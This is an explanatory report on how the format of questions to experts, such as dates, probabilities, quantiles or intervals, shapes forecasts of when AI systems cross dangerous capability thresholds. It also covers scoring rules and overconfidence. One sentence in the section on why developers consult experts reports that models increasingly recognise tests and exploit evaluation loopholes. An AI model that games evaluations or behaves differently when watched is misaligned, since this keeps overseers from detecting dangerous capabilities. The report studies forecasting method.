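# Choosing Elicitation Formats for Forecasts of Dangerous AI Capabilities

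## What is forecast and how forecasts are judged

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking people with relevant knowledge to state their beliefs about an uncertain quantity in a form others can use. Meteorologists, financial analysts and central banks have long used such judgments. AI developers and governments now rely on them to estimate when an AI system will be able to give serious help with a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack without human guidance, or take over the work of AI research itself. An expert can answer with a date, a probability, a range of years, a set of percentages or a word. The requested form of the answer is the *elicitation format*, and the choice of format matters more than one might expect.

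### Capability thresholds

Most of these questions concern a *capability threshold*, which is a level of AI ability, written down in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards once a system reaches it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes several in its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A system reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches a higher threshold, for novel weapons, if it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

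OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met this threshold. By September 1, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet it.

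Such definitions are less precise than they look. OpenAI's lower "High" threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to "novice" actors, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's policy, points out that it is unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two experts who agree entirely about the technology could still forecast dates years apart because they interpret the threshold differently. Anyone who wants a usable forecast has to replace the threshold with a narrower event that a third party could check.

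### Why developers ask experts when they can run tests

Developers test their models extensively, but opinions about future capabilities are still useful, partly because a test covers only a model that already exists. A developer that wants safeguards ready when a model crosses a capability threshold has to start work before then. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for governments as an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

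Tests also measure something narrower than the threshold. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone must judge what a score on laboratory problems implies for a real weapons effort, and the score itself may mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed its AI-research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

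In practice, much already depends on judgment, often that of very few people. When Anthropic decided in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, it relied mostly on specialists who worked with the model and assessed how much it helped. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment that agrees with the decision, estimates that these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. With so few experts, one misunderstood question can change the result.

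Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met on the basis of a forecast. It requires, among other conditions, that the company "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. On November 10, 2026, the company declared in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) defends the logic of counting expectations, arguing that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But he also notes that the filing does not specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

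### Date, probability and harm

The question "When will AI become dangerous?" conflates three quantities. The first is the unknown date T on which a system first crosses the threshold, if one ever does. The second is the probability that T falls on or before a deadline t chosen by the person asking, written P(T ≤ t). The third is the harm that follows a crossing, which depends on who wants to misuse the system, what safeguards they face, and how well everyone else has prepared.

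An expert can think that a model will almost certainly cross a capability threshold but that serious harm is unlikely. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and it released them in July with safeguards it considered sufficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assesses the likelihood of severe harm in deployment separately from capability, taking safeguards into account. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should go further and state the greatest risk they will accept as a probability and severity of harm, with measurable capability thresholds as proxies. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on setting such a tolerance.

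Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system will cross a dangerous capability threshold by the end of 2028, and a 1% chance that such a crossing would lead to a catastrophe. Her probability that both will happen is 0.3%. If one panellist reports 30% and another reports 0.3%, they may hold the same views but be forecasting different events.

The date also needs a clear definition, because a crossing, its demonstration and its announcement can be months apart. According to Zinner, the nonprofit evaluator METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its AI-research threshold by July 15, 2026, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic's declaration came almost four months later. A forecaster asked in June for "the date" could have meant the date of the crossing or of the declaration.

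### One belief in several formats

Suppose an expert is forecasting when a randomised trial will first show that AI doubles novices' success rate at a set of laboratory tasks. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign novices to work either with an AI system or with only ordinary tools, then compare the share of each group that completes the tasks. The increase due to AI access is called *uplift*. If 15% succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, AI has doubled the success rate. The expert is forecasting when a trial will show this doubling, not when AI will become able to produce it, since a capable model could exist for a year before anyone runs the trial.

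The expert thinks there is a 10% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2034. These are four points on a *cumulative distribution function*, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which gives the probability that the event has happened by each date t. The curve can't fall as t increases, and it levels off at the probability that the event ever happens, which may be less than 100%. Here, the last 10% covers both "after 2034" and "never". If "never" has any probability, the average date does not exist, but the median is still the end of 2029. This is one reason to ask for a median instead of an average.

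An analyst could obtain parts of this same belief in quite different ways:

| Format | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles | By what date is the result 10%, 50% and 90% likely? | End of 2027, end of 2029, end of 2034 |
| Interval | Which range of dates has an 80% chance of containing the result? | End of 2027 to end of 2034 |
| Probability | How likely is the result by the end of 2028? | 30% |
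| Probability bins | How do you spread 100% over these periods? | Up to end of 2027: 10%; 2028: 20%; 2029: 20%; 2030–2034: 40%; later or never: 10% |
| Verbal scale | Which word describes the chance by the end of 2028? | "Unlikely" |

A *quantile* is the value that the forecaster thinks has a given chance of not being exceeded, so her 10% quantile is the end of 2027. To get it, the analyst asks a *fixed-probability question*, giving her the probability and asking for the date. In a *fixed-value question*, the analyst gives the date and asks for the probability. *Probability bins* are ranges that together cover every possible outcome. The probability in each bin is found by subtraction, so 30% by the end of 2028 minus 10% by the end of 2027 leaves 20% for 2028. Adding the bins back up recovers the curve at their edges. Reporting the forecast as a word loses the most information, since a reader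 who sees "unlikely" may think of 10%.

Even the full set of answers leaves parts of her curve unspecified. It rises from 50% at the end of 2029 to 90% at the end of 2034, but she hasn't said whether it rises steadily. If it does, it gains eight points a year and reaches 58% at the end of 2030.

The curve also determines how she should update her forecast if nothing happens. Suppose 2027 ends with no such trial and no other news. She drops the 10% she had given that period and scales the remaining 90% up to 100%, which raises the chance for 2028 from 20% to about 22%. Her median moves from the end of 2029 to about August 2030, assuming a steady climb. Her view of the technology hasn't changed, so a median that moves back some months as time passes is not in itself a sign of a bad forecaster.

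### Calibration and informativeness

If the trial result arrives in 2028, that alone won't show whether 30% was a poor forecast, because things with a 30% chance do happen. A series of forecasts, however, can be checked for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30%, about 30% occur. For intervals, the usual measure is the hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the true value. *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators* (Han and Budescu, 2019) gives the example of a judge who states 90% intervals for ten stock prices and captures eight of them, a hit rate of 80%. Someone whose intervals contain the true value less often than claimed shows *overconfidence*, which many experiments have found to be common.

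Ten intervals are too few to assess calibration reliably, because even a perfectly calibrated judge would capture the true value in eight or fewer of them about 26% of the time by chance. This is a problem for forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities, where an expert may wait years for a handful of questions to resolve.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30% of the events in some class occur, a forecaster who answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster can also calibrate a set of 90% intervals by making nine out of ten so wide that they almost certainly contain the true value and the tenth so narrow that it almost certainly misses. Forecasts are therefore also judged on *informativeness*, which is how narrowly they concentrate probability. The expert in the example has an 80% interval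 of seven years. A colleague whose interval runs from 2027 to 2060 gives a government much less help in deciding when to have safeguards in place. But a narrower forecast is more useful only if the forecaster is also well calibrated, and a panel that rewards experts for sounding decisive will tend to collect overconfident ones.

### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and its outcome, and it can reward both calibration and informativeness. The standard choice for probabilities is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Our expert's 30% for the end of 2028 scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the result arrives by then and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. Some authors add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score,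 so Han and Budescu's scale runs from 0 to 2. Published scores are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

The difference is squared so that an expert gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which simplifies to (r − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when r = p. With a belief of 30%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports it honestly and 0.25 if she reports 10% or 50%. If the difference weren't squared, an honest 30% would give her an expected score of 0.42 and a false 0% only 0.30, so the rule would reward rounding forecasts to 0% or 100%.

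Dates and other quantities need a different rule, the *quantile score*, also known as the pinball score. Suppose the forecaster gives the date q as her quantile at level a, and the event happens at x. If x is later than q, the score is a × (x − q). If x is earlier, it is (1 − a) × (q − x). Lower is again better. Let the trial result arrive at the end of 2031:

- Her 10% quantile, the end of 2027, is four years too early and costs 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.
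- Her median, the end of 2029, is two years too early and costs 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.
- Her 90% quantile, the end of 2034, is three years too late and costs 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

The unequal weights reward honesty. Suppose she considers moving her 90% quantile slightly later. This adds 0.1 per year of shift to her penalty if the result comes before that date, which she thinks is 90% likely, and subtracts 0.9 per year if it comes afterwards, which she thinks is 10% likely. The expected increase and decrease are both 0.09 per year, so she gains nothing by moving. If her quantile were earlier, the expected decrease would be larger and she should move it later; if it were later, she should move it earlier. Had she named the end of 2030 to sound more definite, her penalty for that quantile would have been 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 instead of 0.3.

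Han and Budescu also describe the Q score, which applies the same idea to a whole interval. It penalises width and adds a further penalty when the truth falls outside. For her 80% interval, the width penalty is 0.1 × 7 years = 0.7, which equals the sum of the penalties for her 10% and 90% quantiles above.

Statisticians call rules of this kind *proper*. The guarantee covers only a forecaster who wants the best expected score. Someone who wants to come first in a tournament may do better with a bold gamble. The 30% forecast for the end of 2028 can be given a Brier score on that day whatever happens, but the quantile score can't be calculated without the date the trial succeeds, and if it never succeeds, the penalty keeps growing without limit. An organiser can avoid this by scoring any date after a cut-off, such as 2040, as if it were the cut-off. The forecaster's three quantiles all fall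 before then, so they remain her best answers.

### Equivalent questions, different answers

The evidence suggests that many people do not carry a curve like F in their heads and read their answers off it, so the choice of format may affect what they forecast. In one comparison that Han and Budescu review, by Klayman and colleagues in 1999, overconfidence was about 5% when people gave probabilities and 45% when they gave 90% intervals, which means the intervals contained the true value less than half the time. Budescu and Du, who in 2007 had the same accounting students forecast stock prices in both formats, found no difference in miscalibration. Such comparisons are rare and hard to make because Brier scores and hit rates are on different scales.

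The expert with the laboratory trial might name the end of 2029 when asked for the date by which the result is 50% likely, but answer 35% when asked on another day how likely it is by the end of 2029. Either at least one answer misstates her belief, or she had no settled belief until someone asked. An analyst who asked her only one of the questions would not see the inconsistency.

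## Asking for a date or asking for a probability

The laboratory-trial expert's two answers for the end of 2029, 50% and 35%, concern the same point on her curve. The fixed-probability question gives her a probability and asks for a date, while the fixed-value question gives her a date and asks for a probability. If she used one curve for both, then when asked how likely the result is by the date she gave for 50%, she should answer 50%.

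An analyst can use the same logic to check a group for inconsistency without asking anyone both questions. A consistent expert whose 50% date is within 20 years must also think the event at least 50% likely within 20 years, and vice versa. Suppose an organiser randomly splits a large panel and asks one half for their 50% date and the other half for the probability within 20 years. Apart from chance, the share of the first half who name a date within 20 years should equal the share of the second half who answer 50% or more. If the median date is 20 years away, the median probability for 20 years should be 50%.

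### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The research group AI Impacts has run this comparison on AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2023 wave of the group's Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The group contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. The researchers randomly assigned respondents, in equal proportions, to answer either date questions or probability questions throughout the survey.

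One of the main questions was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The date group gave the number of years until this had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The probability group gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Other respondents forecast the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. For that question, the probability group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years.

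Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median raw answers:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until it is 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until it is 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until it is 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

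When asked about tasks, the median respondent in the date group put the 50% point 20 years away. If the format made no difference, the probability group's median for 20 years would also have been 50%, but it was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. The 10% point was also twice as far away in the probability group, at ten years rather than five.

The two groups' answers about occupations overlap less, but they can still be compared. The date group's median answers were 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance. A straight line between those points gives about a 23% chance at 50 years, compared with the probability group's median of 10%.

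Medians are the safer summary here because a few extreme answers can distort a mean. Grace and her colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so the mean date for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years away. For their own comparison, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves within each group. On tasks, the averaged curve reached 50% after 17 years in the date group and after 34 in the probability group, so the doubling appears in both the medians and the averaged curves.

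The gap between formats is large by the standards of the field. When Grace and her colleagues pooled both formats, the 50% date for AI doing every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date in the 2022 survey. Changing the format within a single year moved the date by 17 years. The trend over time is still informative, because each wave used both formats and even the 2023 probability group, which leaned later, gave an earlier date than the pooled 2022 forecast. But the date itself is in doubt, because 2047 is a compromise between two groups that gave quite different answers.

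### Tasks or occupations

Rewording the event changed the answers more than changing the format did. In the date group, the median 50% date was 20 years away for "every task" and 70 years away for "every occupation". In the probability group, the median probability for 20 years out was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. With the formats pooled, the 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years. The difference also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

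This is odd, because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would take another seven decades to automate. Grace and colleagues point out that reaching the first milestone seems to imply having reached the second or being close to it.

This comparison is less controlled than the one between formats, because the questions differed in more than one word. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before forecasting full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may well make full automation feel more distant. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues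 (2024) suggest two other possible explanations. People may imagine physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, and they may read the occupation question as being about adoption, even though the definition included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

That last misreading appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, which describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If policy researchers summarising the survey can misread it this way, some respondents probably did too.

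The choice of wording also affects which forecast reaches other readers. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the preprint and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both. He recommends pooling the two questions into a single headline result so that people can't pick the one they prefer. Pooling would help against selective quotation, but it would be wrong for a capability threshold. If experts give dates decades apart for "can help a novice make a weapon" and "can complete each laboratory step", the organiser needs to find out which event they had in mind before averaging anything.

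### Later evidence on the gap

The probability format produced later forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It is harder to establish whether it still does. In July 2025 Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to a forum question titled *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 wave as the most recent large survey of experts. They estimated that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years within one definition, somewhat less than the 17 years in the survey's own figures for tasks.

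A newer survey of AI researchers, reported in November 2026, found that more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This finding is about what researchers want and has no bearing on whether they give later dates when asked for probabilities, so the 2023 wave remains the best evidence on that question.

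It also doesn't show how large the gap would be over a short horizon. The earliest year in the probability questions was ten years away, while a developer deciding when to strengthen its safeguards may care about the next 12 months. The doubling might carry over, so that a panel's median of one year becomes two, or the gap might shrink as the evidence gets more concrete.

### Possible causes of the gap

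*Anchoring*, the tendency of an answer to drift towards a number a person has just seen, may contribute to the gap for milestones that people expect soon, but it can't fully explain the gap. The probability group saw 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years on the screen. If someone expects a milestone in five years, a list that runs to 50 may suggest that the sensible range is longer. But the same list should pull people who expect full automation in 70 years towards an earlier date, so the probability group should have given earlier forecasts for it than the date group. It gave later ones, with 10% at 50 years against the 23% implied by the dates. People also didn't just fill in a standard low, middle and high number, since their median for 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

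Reluctance to state high probabilities does not seem to explain the gap between the two groups. Someone who privately thinks 90% might write 70% to leave room for error, which would make the probability group look late. The gap should then be concentrated at high probabilities and disappear at low ones. For tasks, however, it already appears at 10%, where the date group's median is five years and the probability group's is ten. For occupations, every median in the probability group is 10% or less, so respondents had few high numbers to avoid.

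Adamczewski's figures for retail salespeople are more direct. Respondents were willing to give high probabilities that machines could fully take over this job by 2073, with a median of 90% and more than a quarter answering 100%. There was still a gap between the two formats. About 85% of the date group said the probability would reach 50% by 2043, but the probability group's median for that year was only 50%, and a quarter of that group gave 30% or less.

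Respondents certainly round their answers. Medians of 5, 20 and 50 years, or 10%, 30% and 50%, are typical of people who have no precise view. But rounding 25 years to 20, or 34% to 30%, changes an answer by only a few years or points, and rounding would have to change the typical answer by 20 points to explain the gap on tasks. Rounding at the extremes also shifts forecasts in both directions. Rounding 2% down to 0% makes full automation look later, while rounding 97% up to 100% makes the automation of sales jobs look earlier. Rounding may explain why the median chance of full automation within ten years is exactly zero, but it doesn't explain why the format affects answers so consistently.

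Another possible, less obvious cause of the gap is that some respondents seem to have misread the three probabilities as shares of a total. Someone who puts 20% on the first ten years, 30% on the next ten and 50% on the period after that should enter the running totals, 20%, 50% and 100%. If she enters 20%, 30% and 50%, the analyst will think she expects the milestone much later than she does. Grace and colleagues removed 117 answers that added up to 100% from people who had elsewhere given probabilities that fell over time. They couldn't identify people who made the same mistake but always entered rising numbers, so some of these answers probably remain. This could widen the gap for tasks, but it doesn't explain the gap for occupations, where the medians of 0%, 2% and 10% add up to far less than 100%.

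The date question, "In how many years will this be 90% likely?", also implies that the milestone will become 90% likely at some point. A respondent who thinks there is a 40% chance that it never happens has no number to give. She can write "never", but she may instead name a year despite her doubt, or leave the box empty, and the researchers dropped empty answers as incomplete. Either way, the date group ends up looking more confident that the milestone will arrive. On the probability question, she can express the same doubt by entering a lower percentage.

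The survey results show that reluctance to give high numbers, rounding and the simplest form of anchoring are not sufficient explanations on their own. They can't separate a milder effect of the years shown from the effect of presupposing that the event will happen, because each respondent saw only one format and the researchers never varied the years within a question. The longest horizon was 40 years for tasks and 50 for everything else, but the events differed too, so comparing those questions doesn't isolate the effect of the years. An organiser could test anchoring by showing half the probability group 5, 10 and 20 years and the other half 10, 20 and 50, then comparing their answers for the two years that both saw. To test the effect of the presupposition, the organiser could first ask some of the date group whether they expect the event ever to happen.

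Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable" rather than describe the spread of answers as disagreement. This seems at least partly right. If many respondents form a view only when asked, neither format elicits a belief they already held, so it makes little sense to ask which group misreported its belief.

### What controlled experiments show

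None of this establishes which format is better. Grace and colleagues wrote in the preprint that they did not know which was more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight. Experiments can compare the formats' accuracy on questions with checkable answers, although two experiments seem at first to contradict each other.

Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, tested two versions of a decision-analysis method that uses a probability wheel, a disc whose coloured sector shows a chance as a share of the circle. In the fixed-probability version, participants arrived at values of an uncertain quantity by comparing it with a wheel set to a given chance. In the fixed-value version, they arrived at probabilities through comparisons with given values of the quantity. The fixed-value version had a slight but consistent advantage. Its answers were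 more accurate and precise, and they were more often in the right order, meaning that no higher value received a lower cumulative probability. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

The second comparison, between quantiles and probability bins, favours quantiles. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), recruited 1,147 people online for a series of seven surveys, five of which involved forecasting. One question was about the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble on May 31, 2024. In the quantile format, participants typed the values they thought the rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. In the bin format, they divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". Each participant answered the same two sets of six questions in the first and last forecasting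 surveys, with the formats swapped.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether people who forecast well on one occasion also do so on another. The correlation between accuracy in the first survey and accuracy in the last was .58 with quantiles and .26 with bins. Squaring these correlations shows that one survey's scores accounted for about 34% of the variation in the other's with quantiles and 7% with bins. Scores from the three surveys in between accounted for 66% of the variation in first and last survey accuracy with quantiles and 17% with bins.

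Scores within a single sitting also agreed better for quantile questions than for bins. *Cronbach's alpha* measures how consistently a set of questions ranks the same people, and it approaches 1 when the questions rank them in much the same way. It ranged from .54 to .76 for sets of six quantile questions and from .06 to .56 for bins, so some sets of bin questions gave almost no consistent information about who was good at forecasting.

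Part of the reason is how bins are scored. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that when the outcome was unsurprising, bin scores fell within a narrow range, which made good and mediocre forecasters hard to tell apart. When the outcome was a surprise, only poor forecasters who happened to put an extreme probability on the right bin could earn a perfect score. A quantile score always reflects how far off each answer was, so it loses less information.

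But participants made more mistakes with quantiles. Some typed the five values in reverse order. Others entered numbers that rose and then fell, as if they were describing how likely each outcome was. The bin format hides errors of this kind, because any percentages that add up to 100% produce a valid curve, even if the person misunderstood the question.

These mistakes complicate the case for quantiles. Someone who misreads the boxes in the first survey may well misread them in the last and score badly both times. That would raise the correlation between the two scores, even though the low scores reflected a failure to understand the format rather than a lack of foresight. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the simulations reported in the paper version of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recovering a forecaster's skill also took fewer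 quantile questions than probability questions. But on a panel of specialists who have had the format explained to them, the advantage of quantiles could be smaller than the gap between .58 and .26 suggests.

### Why both experiments can be right

Zhu and colleagues measured *reliability*, meaning how consistently a format ranks people, rather than how accurate their forecasts are. A format that added five years to every expert's date could still rank the experts perfectly. The study doesn't show which format produces more accurate forecasts, partly because it scored quantiles and bins by different rules, on scales with no common unit. Its results are therefore compatible with Abbas and colleagues' finding that fixed values gave greater accuracy.

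The two studies also used different interfaces. Abbas and colleagues guided people through comparisons between a quantity and a coloured wheel, so no one had to come up with a number for "25% likely" unaided. Zhu and colleagues had people enter quantiles in empty boxes, without that guidance. Both studies still found more incoherent answers when the probability was fixed, which is that format's main weakness. The advantage that Abbas and colleagues found for fixed values was slight, and a modest change in the procedure or the participants might reverse it.

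AI researchers gave incoherent answers, as untrained volunteers did. Grace and colleagues had to discard 555 of 17,793 answers, about 3%, because the stated probability of reaching a milestone was lower by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. In that case, the fixed-value format exposed the confusion. Software can catch such errors in both formats by rejecting a 50% date earlier than the 10% date, or a lower probability for a later year, and asking the expert to look again.

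Neither study shows whether the survey's date group or its probability group was closer to the truth. An organiser who can take a few more minutes of each expert's time therefore has reason to ask in both formats and to follow up on any contradiction.

A survey can also use both formats. In its 2026 survey of an expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It then asked for the year in which respondents expected this to happen, if it did. Respondents who doubted that it would happen could express that doubt in the probability instead of in the year.

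The second answer is conditional on the first. Suppose an expert gives an 80% probability that the event happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% probability that it happens by 2045. Her overall probability for 2045 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Her overall 50% date comes later, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. An analyst who recorded 2045 as her ordinary median date would overstate her probability that the event happens by then.

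## Intervals and overconfidence

A median date alone doesn't show a developer how early a model might cross a capability threshold. An interval does, but the intervals people state are usually too narrow. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reports that often only about 40% of true values fall within intervals that people call 100% certain.

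The early end of the interval matters most for safeguards. If an expert's 80% interval starts at the end of 2027, she is giving a 10% chance that the threshold is crossed before then. If her 80% intervals contain the truth only half the time and miss equally often on each side, the actual chance is 25%.

Soll and Klayman found in 2004 that the main cause of overconfidence was intervals that were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration required. If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval at 40% of its proper width contains the truth about 49% of the time. Inconsistent widths also cause overconfidence, even when the average width is right. If half of this forecaster's 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide, the narrow ones contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an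 overall hit rate of 79%.

The bias also depends on the confidence level. In Budescu and Du's 2007 experiment, 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. A correction that works at one level may therefore worsen calibration at another.

### Producing an interval and judging one

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson found in 1999, as Klayman and his colleagues did, that people are far more overconfident when they produce intervals than when they judge probabilities, an effect known as *format dependence*. But their two tasks differed in more than format, because giving a range for Burma's population requires two bounds, while judging whether Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants involves only one.

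Hansson and colleagues removed this difference by having people judge intervals that others had produced. Twenty students each gave 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 each at 50%, 75% and 100% confidence. Another 20 students each received the intervals from one student in the first group, without the confidence levels, and stated the probability that each interval contained the true figure. The second group was overconfident by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the first.

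The judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries. Their overconfidence rose significantly and no longer differed significantly from that of the original producers. Differences in knowledge or caution between the two groups therefore can't explain the result. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) describes two later experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people evaluated intervals instead of producing them.

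### Small samples from memory

Hansson and colleagues explain the effect with a *naïve sampling model*. Someone who doesn't know Burma's population recalls the populations of a few similar countries and treats them as representative of all such countries, without allowing for how small the sample is.

Suppose someone estimating Burma's population recalls three other Asian countries and uses their smallest and largest populations as her 100% interval. If Burma is in effect a fourth random draw from the same group, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size, so it falls inside the interval only half the time. With n remembered countries, the interval contains the true value (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the time, which is still only 75% for seven countries. The researchers ran two million simulated trials on a database of 188 countries, and with three remembered countries the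 100% intervals captured half of the true values, as this reasoning implies.

A second person judges the same interval by recalling three other countries and reporting the share that falls inside it. That share varies between attempts but averages 50%, which is correct. Both people use their memories in the same way, but only the one who turns them into a range ends up badly overconfident.

Narrower intervals also contain too few values. A 50% interval based on four remembered countries contains about 39% of the population values even if it is centred correctly, because small samples tend to be less spread out than the group they come from. The interval is often off-centre as well, which lowers the figure to 34%.

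The model predicts almost no overconfidence among judges, but the student judges were overconfident by about ten points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that this may be because judges and producers recalled some of the same countries. If they recalled exactly the same ones, judging would have no advantage over producing. On an AI panel, specialists who have all read the same few uplift trials may draw on nearly identical examples, so having one specialist check another's interval may add little.

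Later work supports the idea that people rely on a few remembered cases. In four experiments, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found that participants sometimes guessed a value even though questioning showed they knew it was the least likely. A model in which people recall a small sample when asked, limited by short-term memory, predicted the answers better than one in which they had already formed a picture of the whole distribution.

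### Knowing one's ignorance without allowing for it

*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival explanation. It distinguishes variation in the world from a person's ignorance of that variation. In one question, the researchers asked about the daily commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. Even with the full census data, a forecaster couldn't say how long this worker's commute is, because commutes differ. A forecaster who lacks the data may also be wrong about the typical commute, so she should spread her forecast more widely than the census figures are spread.

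In three experiments, participants gave distributions that were roughly as concentrated as the real ones. This made them overconfident, because they had not widened their distributions to account for their own ignorance. They knew their knowledge was limited but did not know how to reflect that in their answers. Urging people to admit what they don't know is therefore unlikely to be enough to correct this overconfidence.

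This result counts against the simplest version of the sampling model. If people copied a small sample directly into their answers, their distributions should have been noticeably more concentrated than the real ones. But the questions covered everyday subjects such as commutes, house prices and temperatures, and participants may have recalled many examples of these. Both explanations could also be true, with small samples mattering most on unfamiliar subjects.

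The remedy for overconfident intervals depends on the cause. If experts recall too few cases, the organiser should help them consider more before they answer. If experts already sense how little they know but can't make their ranges wide enough to reflect it, they need practice with feedback or an explicit procedure for widening them. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities probably need both remedies, since there are few past cases and experts know little about how future models will differ from current ones.

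### One range, two bounds or three points

Small changes in the question can reduce an expert's overconfidence. For the laboratory trial, an organiser could ask for one range of dates with an 80% chance of containing the result. Or she could ask separately for a date that the expert is 90% sure the result will come after and a date that the expert is 90% sure it will come before. Each bound leaves a 10% chance that the result falls outside it, so the two dates also form an 80% interval.

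Soll and Klayman compared these formats and found more overconfidence when people gave a single range. Mandel and colleagues (2020) summarise the proposed explanation in *The Effect of Confidence Interval Construction on Judgment Accuracy*, which is that producing each bound separately makes people consider more evidence. An expert asked first for an early date has to think about what could make the trial succeed quickly. When she is then asked for a late date, she looks for possible delays.

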